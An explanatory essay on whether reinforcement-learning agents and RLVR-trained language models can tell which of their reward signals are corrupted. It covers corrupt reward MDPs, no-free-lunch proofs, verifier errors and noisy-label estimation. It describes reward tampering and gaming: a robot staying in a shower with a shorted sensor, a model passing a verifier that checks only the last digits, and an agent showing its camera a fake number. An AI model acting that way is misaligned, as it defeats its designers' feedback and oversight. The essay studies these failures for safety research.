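# Can a learning agent tell which of its own feedback signals have been tampered with?

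## The problem: rewards that may be false in some situations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment (for a household robot, which room it is in and what lies on the floor) and picks an *action* (move, sweep, wait). The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that rates the result. Sutton and Barto draw this as a loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

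The agent learns from the reward alone, without being shown the right action, so it comes to do whatever the reward favours.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s) that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The textbook version treats the reward as correct by definition, but a real machine has to get it from a source such as a sensor, a scoring program, or a person pressing a button. Sensors fail, programs contain bugs, and people make mistakes or are deceived.

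*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets its reward from an electronic sensor. When the robot stands in the shower, water short-circuits the sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward. The designers wanted a useful robot, and standing in the shower isn't useful. But it earns the maximum reward, so a robot that learns well will end up staying there.

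The learning algorithm is working correctly. It increases the reward it receives, but that reward is false in one room. To find this out for itself, the robot would have to conclude that its feedback is worthless in the shower and reliable in the kitchen, and weigh the two accordingly.

### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues turned the example into a mathematical object, the *corrupt reward MDP*. It is an ordinary MDP with one part added. The *true reward* function, written Ṙ, gives the reward that the designers intend for each state. The added part is a *corruption function* C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the number that actually reaches the agent. That number is the *observed reward*:

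R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript on C carries most of the meaning. Each state has its own corruption function, so the feedback can be perfect in one room and useless in the next. With some invented numbers, and rewards between 0 and 1, the robot's house might look like this:

| State | True reward Ṙ | Corruption function | Observed reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, baking a cake | 0.7 | r ↦ r (no change) | 0.7 |
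| Hallway, standing idle | 0.1 | r ↦ r (no change) | 0.1 |
| Shower | 0 | r ↦ 1 (always the maximum) | 1 |

The robot receives only the rewards in the last column. A state is *corrupt* when its true and observed rewards differ, and in this example only the shower is corrupt.

The definition applies whatever the cause of the error. Everitt and colleagues use it for the shower, for an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, and for a boat-racing program that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained in 2016. That program learned to score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The definition also puts no limit on the size of the error. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the true and observed rewards are always close, but decided against it because all their examples break that assumption, including the shower, where the two rewards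 differ by as much as the scale allows.

The corruption function also determines how much information a false reading carries about the true reward. In the shower, the agent observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is, so the reading carries no information about how the designers value showering. A sensor that swapped high and low rewards (r ↦ 1 − r) would mislead an agent that trusted it just as badly, but an agent that knew about the swap could recover the true reward.

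The agent sees which state it is in and can use the whole history of its states, actions and observed rewards. It does not know Ṙ or C. At most, it knows a class of possible environments that includes its own. In standard reinforcement learning, each state is what Everitt and colleagues call *self-observing*, meaning the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. This is a problem for the robot, because its only readings about the shower come from a sensor that is under water at the time.

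For simplicity, the model assumes that the agent always perceives its state correctly and that the corruption function is fixed, so a given state always distorts the reward in the same way. Everitt and colleagues list how to relax each assumption as an open question. The second question becomes pressing when the agent, or someone else, can change how the feedback works.

### Noise, systematic error and tampering

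Engineers usually divide the error of a measurement into a random and a systematic part, as the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) does in its guide to measurement uncertainty. Random error comes from unpredictable variation in the conditions and has an expected value of zero. JCGM's vocabulary of the field defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement.

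The arithmetic of averaging shows why the difference matters. Write the i-th reading in some state as r + b + ε_i, where r is the true reward, b is the systematic error and ε_i is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of n independent readings is then

r + b + (ε₁ + … + ε_n)/n

The last term has standard deviation σ/√n, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of readings n grows, but b does not depend on n. Suppose flickering light in the kitchen makes the robot's sensor readings vary with σ = 0.2. After a hundred visits, the random part of the average has a standard deviation of only 0.02, and the robot has quite a good estimate of the value of baking. In the shower, the true reward is 0 and b is 1, so the average is still 1 after a hundred visits. The shower readings also do not vary at all, so a robot that judged feedback by its steadiness would rate them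 as more reliable than the kitchen readings.

Most reinforcement learning methods allow for rewards that are noisy in the first sense. Everitt and colleagues point out that corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one. An engineer who knows the size of a systematic error can subtract it. But JCGM's vocabulary defines that error relative to a reference, such as a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty, and the robot has no second, dry sensor to serve as one.

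*Tampering* is corruption caused by someone or something acting on the feedback channel, whether an outside attacker or the agent itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies tampering by the agent and distinguishes two routes. The agent may alter the reward function (the program that turns information about the world into a reward) or the human feedback that trains it. A cleaning robot would do this if it rewrote its scoring code. The agent may instead alter the information that goes into the program, as the robot would if it taped a photograph of a spotless floor over its camera. A more realistic example of tampering involves a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough game-playing agent could use the bug to set the score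 directly.

The boat that circled in the lagoon exploited a rule that the designers had written badly, but it left the scoring untouched. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering. The corrupt reward MDP counts both as corruption, because in both the observed reward is high and the true reward is low. The shower example falls somewhere between the two. The first short circuit is an accident, but once the robot returns for more reward, its own behaviour keeps the sensor broken. Whether to call that tampering is partly a matter of taste.

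In practice, tampering differs from an ordinary fault because an attacker can adapt. A wet sensor fails the same way every time, and someone who studied it for long enough could describe how. An attacker can pick the states where a false reward does the most damage or is least noticeable, and can change the pattern after somebody has found it. Averaging the readings doesn't help either, because the attacker can push them all in the same direction.

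### Verifiers: the same problem in language models

Much of the recent work on false rewards concerns language models. Developers train these models to reason by a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 model and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The language model is the policy. It receives a question and writes a group of answers to it, and a *verifier*, which is a program or another model, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group,

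A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

and makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. In terms of the corrupt reward MDP, a question together with an answer plays the part of a state, and the verdict of the verifier is the observed reward.

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by how they check a response. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. An execution-based checker runs a program through a set of tests or passes a mathematical proof to proof-checking software. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the response and judges it. Each can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a reward for a wrong answer, for instance when a faulty program passes because the tests don't cover the fault. A *false negative* is a reward withheld from a right answer, for instance when the key has "1/2", the model writes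 "0.5", and the checker compares them character by character.

The errors can come from the answer key, the step that extracts the answer, the checker itself, or access that lets the model alter its verifier. Altering the verifier is tampering, while the other errors are closer to the shower example.

The distinction between noise and systematic error also applies to verifiers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the verifier V with a hypothetical perfect verifier V*, which is usually impractical or impossible to run in training. Errors are random if, given V*'s verdict, they do not depend on the question or the answer, as if someone flipped a fixed share of the verdicts at random. They are systematic if they depend on what the question and the answer contain, for example if any answer with a certain keyword passes. A model can learn to exploit that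 error by producing the keyword, but it cannot learn to trigger random errors.

When rewards are only ever 0 or 1, an error can only raise a true 0 or lower a true 1, so even random errors do not have mean zero. Under *constant-rate noise*, a verifier flips every verdict with the same probability. If that probability is one in ten, the average reward is 0.1 for wrong answers and 0.9 for right ones. Both averages are off by 0.1 on every question, but right answers still get the higher average. If the probability varies from one question or answer to another, the noise is *state-dependent*, and a wrong answer in one place can have a higher average reward than a right answer in another.

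### What the agent would have to estimate

An agent that could tell where its feedback goes wrong would have a *reliability estimate* for each state, a number for how much to trust the feedback there. In the simplest version, this is the probability that the observed reward in state s equals the true one, such as 0.98 for the kitchen and 0.03 for the shower. The agent could then learn almost fully from the kitchen readings and almost entirely ignore those from the shower. A single estimate for the whole house would not be enough, because even if a sensor works in 99 places out of 100, an agent seeking high reward will head for the one place where the sensor wrongly reports it.

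Such an estimate can fail by *missed tampering*, where the agent trusts corrupt feedback, or by a *false alarm*, where it distrusts sound feedback. (I use the first term even though the corruption may have an innocent cause.) A robot that rates the shower at 0.95 goes to the shower and stays there. A robot that rates the kitchen at 0.05 ignores good information about baking and may never learn to do it well. If the sound feedback is a person's correction of a bad habit, a false alarm also leaves the habit in place. An agent that demands more evidence before it trusts a reading will miss less corruption but raise more false alarms.

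Before asking how accurate an estimate is, one has to ask whether the data could determine the quantity at all. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the probability distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely, so that enough data would reveal it. If a bathroom scale shows 72 kilograms, the person on it may weigh 72, or may weigh 70 on a scale that adds two. Repeating the measurement a thousand times does not help, because both explanations predict the same readings. The person's weight is therefore not identifiable from the scale alone. It becomes identifiable once someone puts a ten-kilogram weight on the scale and sees what it shows.

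The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 for baking. One explanation is that the shower reward is false and the designers want cakes. Another is that the shower reward is correct, the designers want a robot that showers, and the corrupt reward is the one for baking, which Everitt and colleagues call the "cake-reward". People find the second explanation absurd only because they know things about houses and robots that the rewards don't contain. Both explanations predict exactly the same observed rewards, whatever the robot does.

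A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, though this may take more data than anyone will ever collect. If a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot determine it. The agent then needs either an assumption that rules out some of the competing explanations or a new kind of observation for which they predict different results.

Researchers have given five answers to whether an agent can estimate which of its rewards are false. The first is that it cannot do so from rewards alone, which Everitt and colleagues support with a no-free-lunch theorem. The second is that it can, given assumptions about the errors, as Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues propose in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The third is that it can with independent evidence about the same states, and the fourth is that it can from signals inside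 the learner. The fifth is that it is better not to try, and to build a learner that tolerates a limited amount of corruption wherever it occurs, as in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022). Researchers disagree about what the errors in real feedback look like, whether anyone can check an agent's own estimate, and what mistakes in that estimate do once the agent optimises against it.

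## The case that rewards alone cannot reveal their own corruption

The robot in the shower has two explanations for its readings and cannot tell which is right. Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent, however clever, can settle such a question unless something limits how rewards can go wrong. For any world with corrupt rewards, they construct another in which the agent observes exactly the same things but the designers want the opposite. They call the result a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier theorems about optimisation.

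### The mirror-image world

The theorem is about *regret*. Write G(μ, π) for the total true reward that a policy π can expect in a world μ over t steps. The regret of π in μ is

Reg(μ, π) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π),

which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew μ from the start. The agent knows only a class of worlds that contains μ, so Everitt and colleagues look at the *worst-case regret*, the largest regret that π has in any world of the class. Here they make the class as wide as possible. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and any true reward function can occur together with any corruption function. They then prove that the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

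The proof starts from any world μ in the class, with true rewards Ṙ and corruption function C. Its mirror image μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but reversed true rewards and a corruption function that undoes the reversal:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Because the reward values are evenly spaced, 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is, so the mirror image also belongs to the class. The observed reward in the mirror world is

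C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

exactly as in the original. For the robot's house, the construction gives these numbers:

| State | Observed reward in both houses | True reward, original house | True reward, mirror house | Corruption function, mirror house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, baking a cake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | r ↦ 1 − r |
| Hallway, standing idle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | r ↦ 1 − r |
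| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 | r ↦ 1 |

In the mirror house, the designers want a robot that showers, and they would rather it stand idle than bake. The shower reading is now correct, and the kitchen and hallway readings are false.

A policy chooses its actions from the history of states, actions and observed rewards. Those histories have the same probabilities in both worlds, so the policy behaves the same way in both and spends the same amount of time in each state. A step that earns r in the original earns 1 − r in the mirror image, so the two totals add up to the number of steps:

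G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

Let M be the highest total that any policy can get in the original world and m the lowest. Because a policy's totals in the two worlds add up to t, the highest possible total in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − G(μ, π) in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G(μ, π)) = G(μ, π) − m in the mirror world. These regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the original world where this gap is largest proves the theorem.

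If we ignore the time it takes to walk between rooms, the robot's regrets in the two houses add up to 0.7 per step. A robot that always bakes loses nothing in the original house and 0.7 per step in the mirror house, and the reverse is true of one that always showers. A robot that divides its time equally between kitchen and shower loses 0.35 per step in either house, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

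The factor of one half comes from comparing only two worlds, and the worst-case loss over the full class can be much larger. Suppose every reading in a house of n rooms is 0, perhaps because the sensor is dead, and the robot can move about freely. There must be a room where it spends at most 1/n of its time. If the true reward is 1 in that room and 0 everywhere else, the robot loses at least 1 − 1/n per step.

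### What the pairing does to a reliability estimate

The robot computes its reliability estimates from the same history in both houses, so its estimate for the kitchen must be the same in both. The correct value is 1 in the original house and 0 in the mirror house, so any estimate is wrong by at least one half in one of them.

The same argument applies to the verifiers that train language models. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) assume that a verifier accepts every right answer, so its only errors are false positives. They compare two training runs with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. In one run every accepted answer is right, and in the other some are wrong. At the first step both runs draw the same question and answer, receive the same verdict and make the same update, so they also match at the second step, and so on to the end of training.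 A monitor that uses the training record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both runs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing in advance that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help. Moya and colleagues show that for any accepted answer, there is a possible truth under which the monitor mislabels that answer with probability at least one half. A correction based on the record also can't be guaranteed to make false positives rarer without making right answers rarer too, because the two groups could be swapped without changing the record. The record in these proofs includes the model's parameters and gradients, so inspecting the learner's internals does not by itself solve the problem. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for attacks on a reward model: any distribution of observed rewards could have come from either a clean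 system or an attacked one.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had those two digits right but earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. The training record would have been the same if the developers had cared only about the last two digits, and in that case the model would have been close to perfect.

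Preferring the simplest explanation of its rewards gives an agent little reason to rule out mirror worlds, even if they seem contrived. A mirror world takes hardly any longer to describe than the original, since one only has to add "and reverse everything". The simplest explanation is that every reading is correct, which would lead the robot straight to the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found the same difficulty in a related problem, where a program watches someone act and tries to infer what that person wants without knowing how rational the person is. A reasonable preference for simple explanations did not single out the true one from others that lead to high regret. They conclude that the program needs some normative assumptions, which it cannot deduce from observations alone.

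### Two corrupt states are enough

The no-free-lunch theorem allows every conceivable corruption, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising. If anything can happen between the true reward and the sensor, the readings have no connection with what the designers want. The researchers therefore asked how an agent would do in a much easier setting.

In that setting, the designers may have made some states safe, so that feedback there is always correct. At most q of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely. High true rewards are also common. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of one half or more, and similar conditions hold at every other reward level. This last assumption excludes worlds where the agent has no reason to try the only good state.

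Everitt and colleagues compare two agents in this setting. Both are Bayesian, meaning that they start with a probability for each world in the class (the *prior*) and update it as readings come in. The ordinary agent maximises expected observed reward. The CR ("corrupt reward") agent knows that some readings may be false, so it uses them only as evidence and maximises expected *true* reward. Even so, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds with n risky states in which both agents have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step. This is the largest regret possible, because rewards in this class run from 1/n to 1.

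With six risky states, the rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and the worst average regret is 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose the agent visits all six states and finds the readings in the top row of this table. All three worlds below it are possible:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
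| True reward if no state is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if states 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| True reward if states 1 and 5 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

A CR agent that considers corruption rare will expect the most true reward in state 6 and stay there. If no state is corrupt, this is the best choice. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, the agent earns a true reward of only 1/6 per step, when it could earn 1 in state 1.

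An agent with a more suspicious prior can still fail, but in a different world. If it regards a reading of 1 as too good to be true and settles in state 5 instead, it also earns 1/6 per step when states 1 and 5 are corrupt. An agent that cannot learn which states are corrupt typically ends up favouring a particular reading, and the class contains a world in which that reading is false.

Each state always gives the same reading, so the agent learns nothing new after visiting all six states once. The states are also self-observing, meaning that each gives a reading only about itself, so no reading from another state can contradict an exaggerated one in state 6. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction because the agent can receive it about one state while in another.

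The bound also gets worse as corruption becomes rarer. The construction uses at most two corrupt states, one with a false high reading and one with a high true reward that the sensor doesn't show. With a thousand risky states, only 0.2% of them are corrupt, but the worst average regret rises to 0.999.

### How far the two results reach

Both theorems concern worst cases over a class of worlds. For each agent there is a world in which it does badly, but that world may be very unlikely. By definition, the CR agent earns the most true reward on average over its prior. If the prior matches how often the worlds occur, no other agent does better on average. But the theorems imply that rewards alone cannot supply that prior.

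The result about the CR agent also needs a condition on the prior. In at least one world of the class, after the agent has visited every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet this condition, though some very even priors do not. The result applies to agents that commit to the state that looks best. Quantilisation, where an agent picks at random among states with high readings, can limit the loss when few states are corrupt.

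Neither theorem makes every realistic case hopeless. Moya and colleagues say their limits do not imply that every monitor fails on every task, because knowledge of what a task requires can rule out the competing explanations. Someone who knows that water damages electronics can dismiss the mirror house. A language model trained on a lot of text about bathrooms may also be able to dismiss it, but it would then be relying on that text as well as on its rewards.

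### Could the agent experiment on its own feedback?

It seems that an agent willing to investigate should be able to find out which of its rewards are false, just as a scientist who suspects an instrument can test it. The robot could cover its sensor with a towel in the shower, see the reading fall, and conclude that the water had caused the high reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's picture as its reward. The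 box is always right, so the designers have already solved the problem of measuring what they want.

The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera, so either could determine its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these two possibilities the *distal* and *proximal* models of reward, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 on it, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model.

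So the experiment does teach the agent something, namely which physical process produces its reward. But two separate questions are involved, how the channel works and what the designers meant by it, and the experiment answers only the question about the channel:

| Explanation | Predicted reward with the paper in place | After the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The reward follows the box, even when something blocks the camera | 0.4 | Refuted |
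| The reward follows the camera, and the designers care about the number on the box | 1 | Still possible |
| The reward follows the camera, and the designers care about the number the camera sees | 1 | Still possible |

People reject the last explanation because they know why anyone would point a camera at such a box. The agent has seen only the numbers, so it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

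In the corrupt reward MDP, holding up the paper takes the agent to a new state with an observed reward of 1. The true reward there is 0.4 if the designers care about the box and 1 if they care about the camera's number. The experiment adds a row to the table of observed rewards, but the mirror-image construction still works for the longer table. The no-free-lunch theorem holds for every policy, including those that run experiments, and the proof by Moya and colleagues also covers queries to the verifier that depend on the results of earlier queries.

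The towel experiment in the shower doesn't show whether the reward is corrupt either. The robot learns that its reward depends on water reaching the sensor. But a correct reward for baking also depends on something physical, such as light from the cake reaching a camera, and the robot could block that too. A signal isn't false just because it can be blocked. If the designers had told the robot that they care about cakes and not about wet sensors, it could use its experiments to find exactly where the readings depart from what they want. Without that information, it learns how its sensor works but not which readings to trust.

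For an agent that simply maximises its reward, the result is worse than a lack of progress, because the agent has no reason to care what the designers meant. The experiment was itself a small act of tampering. Once the agent has refuted the distal model, it will plan to maximise the number the camera sees, which it can do better by showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it than by improving the world.

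Whether a real agent would run the experiment depends on further assumptions. Cohen assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, that it understands the value of testing them, that it doesn't start out strongly biased towards the distal model, and that the test takes little effort. A chess-playing agent would probably be too biased. "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves planet Earth and a computer simulating the game, so the agent would not spend time on the alternative. Even so, an agent that never runs the experiment has no evidence about which reward the designers meant.

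One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent the trick during training, by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent, for example with a button press, that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model can change to "the reward is the number the camera sees, except when someone presses the button", which fits all the data as well as before. This makes the proximal model slightly more complicated, while the distal model stays the same. With enough such exceptions, an agent that favours simple hypotheses might stop considering the proximal model, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work. It would depend on the designers giving the agent a suitable bias, since the rewards would still fit both models.

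## Estimating error rates when the noise follows a fixed pattern

The no-free-lunch theorem allows the reward to be distorted differently in each state. If the robot's sensor instead makes the same kinds of error in every room, for instance by reading a bad outcome as good 20% of the time, the agent only has to estimate a few error rates rather than a separate corruption function for each room. It can also use all its readings to estimate them.

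Machine learning researchers call this problem *learning with noisy labels*. For example, a program might have to learn to recognise animals from photographs, some of which careless or unsure annotators have mislabelled. Researchers usually assume constant-rate noise, meaning that annotators label dogs as cats at some fixed rate, whichever dog is in the picture. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 is a label, so the same methods apply directly.

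### Correcting a reward when the error rates are known

Let FP be the probability that a true reward of 0 reaches the agent as a 1, and FN the probability that a true 1 reaches it as a 0. The average reading is FP where the true reward is 0, and 1 − FN where it is 1. One formula covers both cases:

E[R̂ | Ṙ] = FP + J · Ṙ, with J = 1 − FP − FN

J, or Youden's index, is the sensor's average reading in good states minus its average reading in bad states. If the false positive rate (FP) is 0.2 and the false negative rate (FN) is 0.1, the average is 0.9 in good states and 0.2 in bad states, so J is 0.7. A sensor that made no errors would have a J of 1.

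To undo the distortion, the agent subtracts FP from each reading and divides by J:

corrected reward = (R̂ − FP) / J

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use this formula to train language models. They adapted it from work on noisy labels that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. With the rates above, an observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.143, and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. Neither number is a possible true reward, but the errors cancel on average:

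| True reward | Readings | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20% of cases, 0 in 80% | 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 90% of cases, 0 in 10% | 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1 |

The correction makes individual readings vary more. The two corrected values lie 1/J apart, which is 1.43 here but 10 if FP is 0.4 and FN is 0.5. In the second case, a learner needs far more readings before the average stabilizes.

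In the shower, the sensor always reads 1, although the true reward is 0. The correction turns each of these readings into 1.143, while a good state elsewhere averages 1 after correction. This widens the shower's lead from 0.1 to 0.143. The correction can't remove the lead because it applies the same increasing linear function to every reading, which preserves the order of the states. The rates of 0.2 and 0.1 are wrong for this room, where FP is 1 and FN is 0, but the right rates would make J zero, and the formula divides by J.

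If the noise has constant rates and J is positive, the states are already in the right order before any correction. The correction restores the scale of the reward, which matters when the reward is weighed against something else. In language-model training, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Noise weakens the reward signal but leaves the penalty at full strength, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with a fixed penalty settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards.

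In this setting, the mirror house from the last section has a negative J. Reversing all the true rewards while keeping the readings changes an FP of 0.2 and an FN of 0.1 to an FP of 0.9 and an FN of 0.8, so J changes from 0.7 to −0.7. El Mansouri and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that J is positive, which means that a reading of 1 is more likely when the true reward is 1. Work on noisy labels relies on similar assumptions. They are reasonable for most sensors and annotators, but an agent cannot confirm them from the readings.

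Constant error rates also limit what the agent learns about any particular state. If half of all states are good, a reading of 1 is correct with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, whether the agent is in the shower or the kitchen.

### Finding the rates without true labels

Someone who knows the true reward in a few hundred cases can estimate the error rates by counting the sensor's mistakes. Without true rewards, the share of readings equal to 1 is not enough to estimate them, because different error rates can produce the same share. For example, if 55% of readings equal 1, the sensor could be perfect and 55% of the states good. The sensor could also have an FP of 0.2 and an FN of 0.1 with 50% of the states good, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55.

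One traditional solution uses *anchor points*, which are inputs that almost certainly belong to a known class, such as a photograph that clearly shows a cat. If such a photograph has a 10% chance of being labeled "dog", then under constant-rate noise 10% of all cat photographs are labeled "dog". Most photographs have only one label, so this probability has to come from a model trained to predict the noisy labels. The standard procedure picks the photograph with the highest predicted probability of the label "cat", assumes that it shows a cat, and uses the model's probabilities for the other labels as the error rates.

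In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that this method is fragile because it depends entirely on the model's prediction at a single point. Such predictions improve slowly when inputs have many features. In the worst case, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and α a measure of how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary average.

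Their alternative replaces the single point with a group. For each label, a program learns to select inputs on which that label is as common as possible, under the condition that it selects at least a given share of the data. The error rates are then the frequencies of the other labels within the group. A small group is likely to be purer, while a large one gives steadier frequencies. For two classes, the guarantee that de Juan and colleagues prove comes down to

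error ≤ (2/J) · (c + e) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

Here m is the size of the group, c is the smallest possible share of wrong-class inputs in a selection of the required size, and e measures how far the learned selection falls short of the best one. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If J is 0.7, c + e is 0.02 and the group has 10,000 members, the estimated rates are within about 0.084 of the true ones with 95% confidence. De Juan and colleagues describe this as the first finite-data guarantee for this problem. It still assumes constant-rate noise and a reasonably pure group for every class. The second assumption is a weaker form of the anchor-point assumption.

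Both methods would go wrong in the robot's house. To find a state whose true reward is certain to be 1, they look for places where the sensor reads 1 as often as possible, and no place does better than the shower. The robot would use the shower as its example of a good state and conclude that its sensor never misses a good outcome.

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, avoid having to find inputs whose true class is certain. They assume that each input has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours, a condition they call *clusterability*. The neighbours are the inputs with the most similar internal representations in a neural network, and the shared class can be unknown. The labels of the three inputs then serve as three attempts to label the same thing.

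Suppose the states of a house come in such threes, and write p for the share of good states. The probability that k neighbouring readings are all 1 is

p(1 − FN)^k + (1 − p)FP^k

The two explanations that agreed on single readings now come apart:

| How often the readings are all 1 | Perfect sensor, 55% good states | FP 0.2, FN 0.1, 50% good states |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two neighbours | 0.55 | 0.425 |
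| Three neighbours | 0.55 | 0.3685 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that the frequencies for single inputs, pairs and triples uniquely determine all the error rates, for any number of classes. The proof assumes that the matrix of error rates is invertible and that the three labels go wrong independently. It also assumes that the most likely label for each class is the correct one, which rules out the mirror image.

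In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the condition that neighbours really share a class held for 99.99% of the photographs when the network was trained on correct labels. It held for about 88% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for about 79% when 40% were wrong. The condition becomes less reliable as the noise gets worse because the network used to measure which photographs are similar has itself been trained on the bad labels.

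The method worked well on real human errors. Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel each of the 50,000 training photographs once. A classifier trained with the estimated rates reached 90.62% accuracy, against 83.50% for ordinary training. Part of that improvement may be possible without estimating error rates, since Co-teaching, which selects reliable examples without them, reached 90.39%.

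The independence assumption fails in the shower. The nearest neighbours of a spot under the water are also under the water, so the robot's sensor is wet there too. The readings at these spots agree perfectly, and the equations would therefore give a low estimate of the sensor's error rate.

### When the error rate varies with the input

Annotators misread blurred photographs more often than sharp ones, so in practice the error rates depend on the input as well as the class. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) state in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that such rates are unidentifiable without constraints. Every photograph could have its own set of rates, and a single label gives very little information about them.

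One remedy is to assume the error rates are constant within small regions. Zhu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 300 overlapping neighbourhoods of about 250 photographs and solved their equations separately in each. When 60% of the labels were wrong in a pattern that depended on the image, the local estimates led to 77.40% accuracy, compared with 70.67% for a single global estimate. On CIFAR-100, the local estimates did worse than the global one, with 49.84% against 52.96%. The matrix of error rates for its hundred classes has 10,000 entries, and each neighbourhood contained only about 10,000 photographs from which to estimate them.

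Cheng and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the closer two inputs are, the more similar their error rates should be. They argue that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label and so make similar mistakes on them. A second network estimates the error rates for each photograph. Training pushes these estimates together for nearby photographs with the same label and apart for nearby photographs with different labels.

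Assuming that neighbouring examples have similar error rates is not enough to determine those rates, because swapping the true classes everywhere gives reversed error rates that vary just as smoothly. Cheng and colleagues also extract a set of "confident clean" examples from the noisy data and learn the rates from those, so their estimates depend on extracting the right examples.

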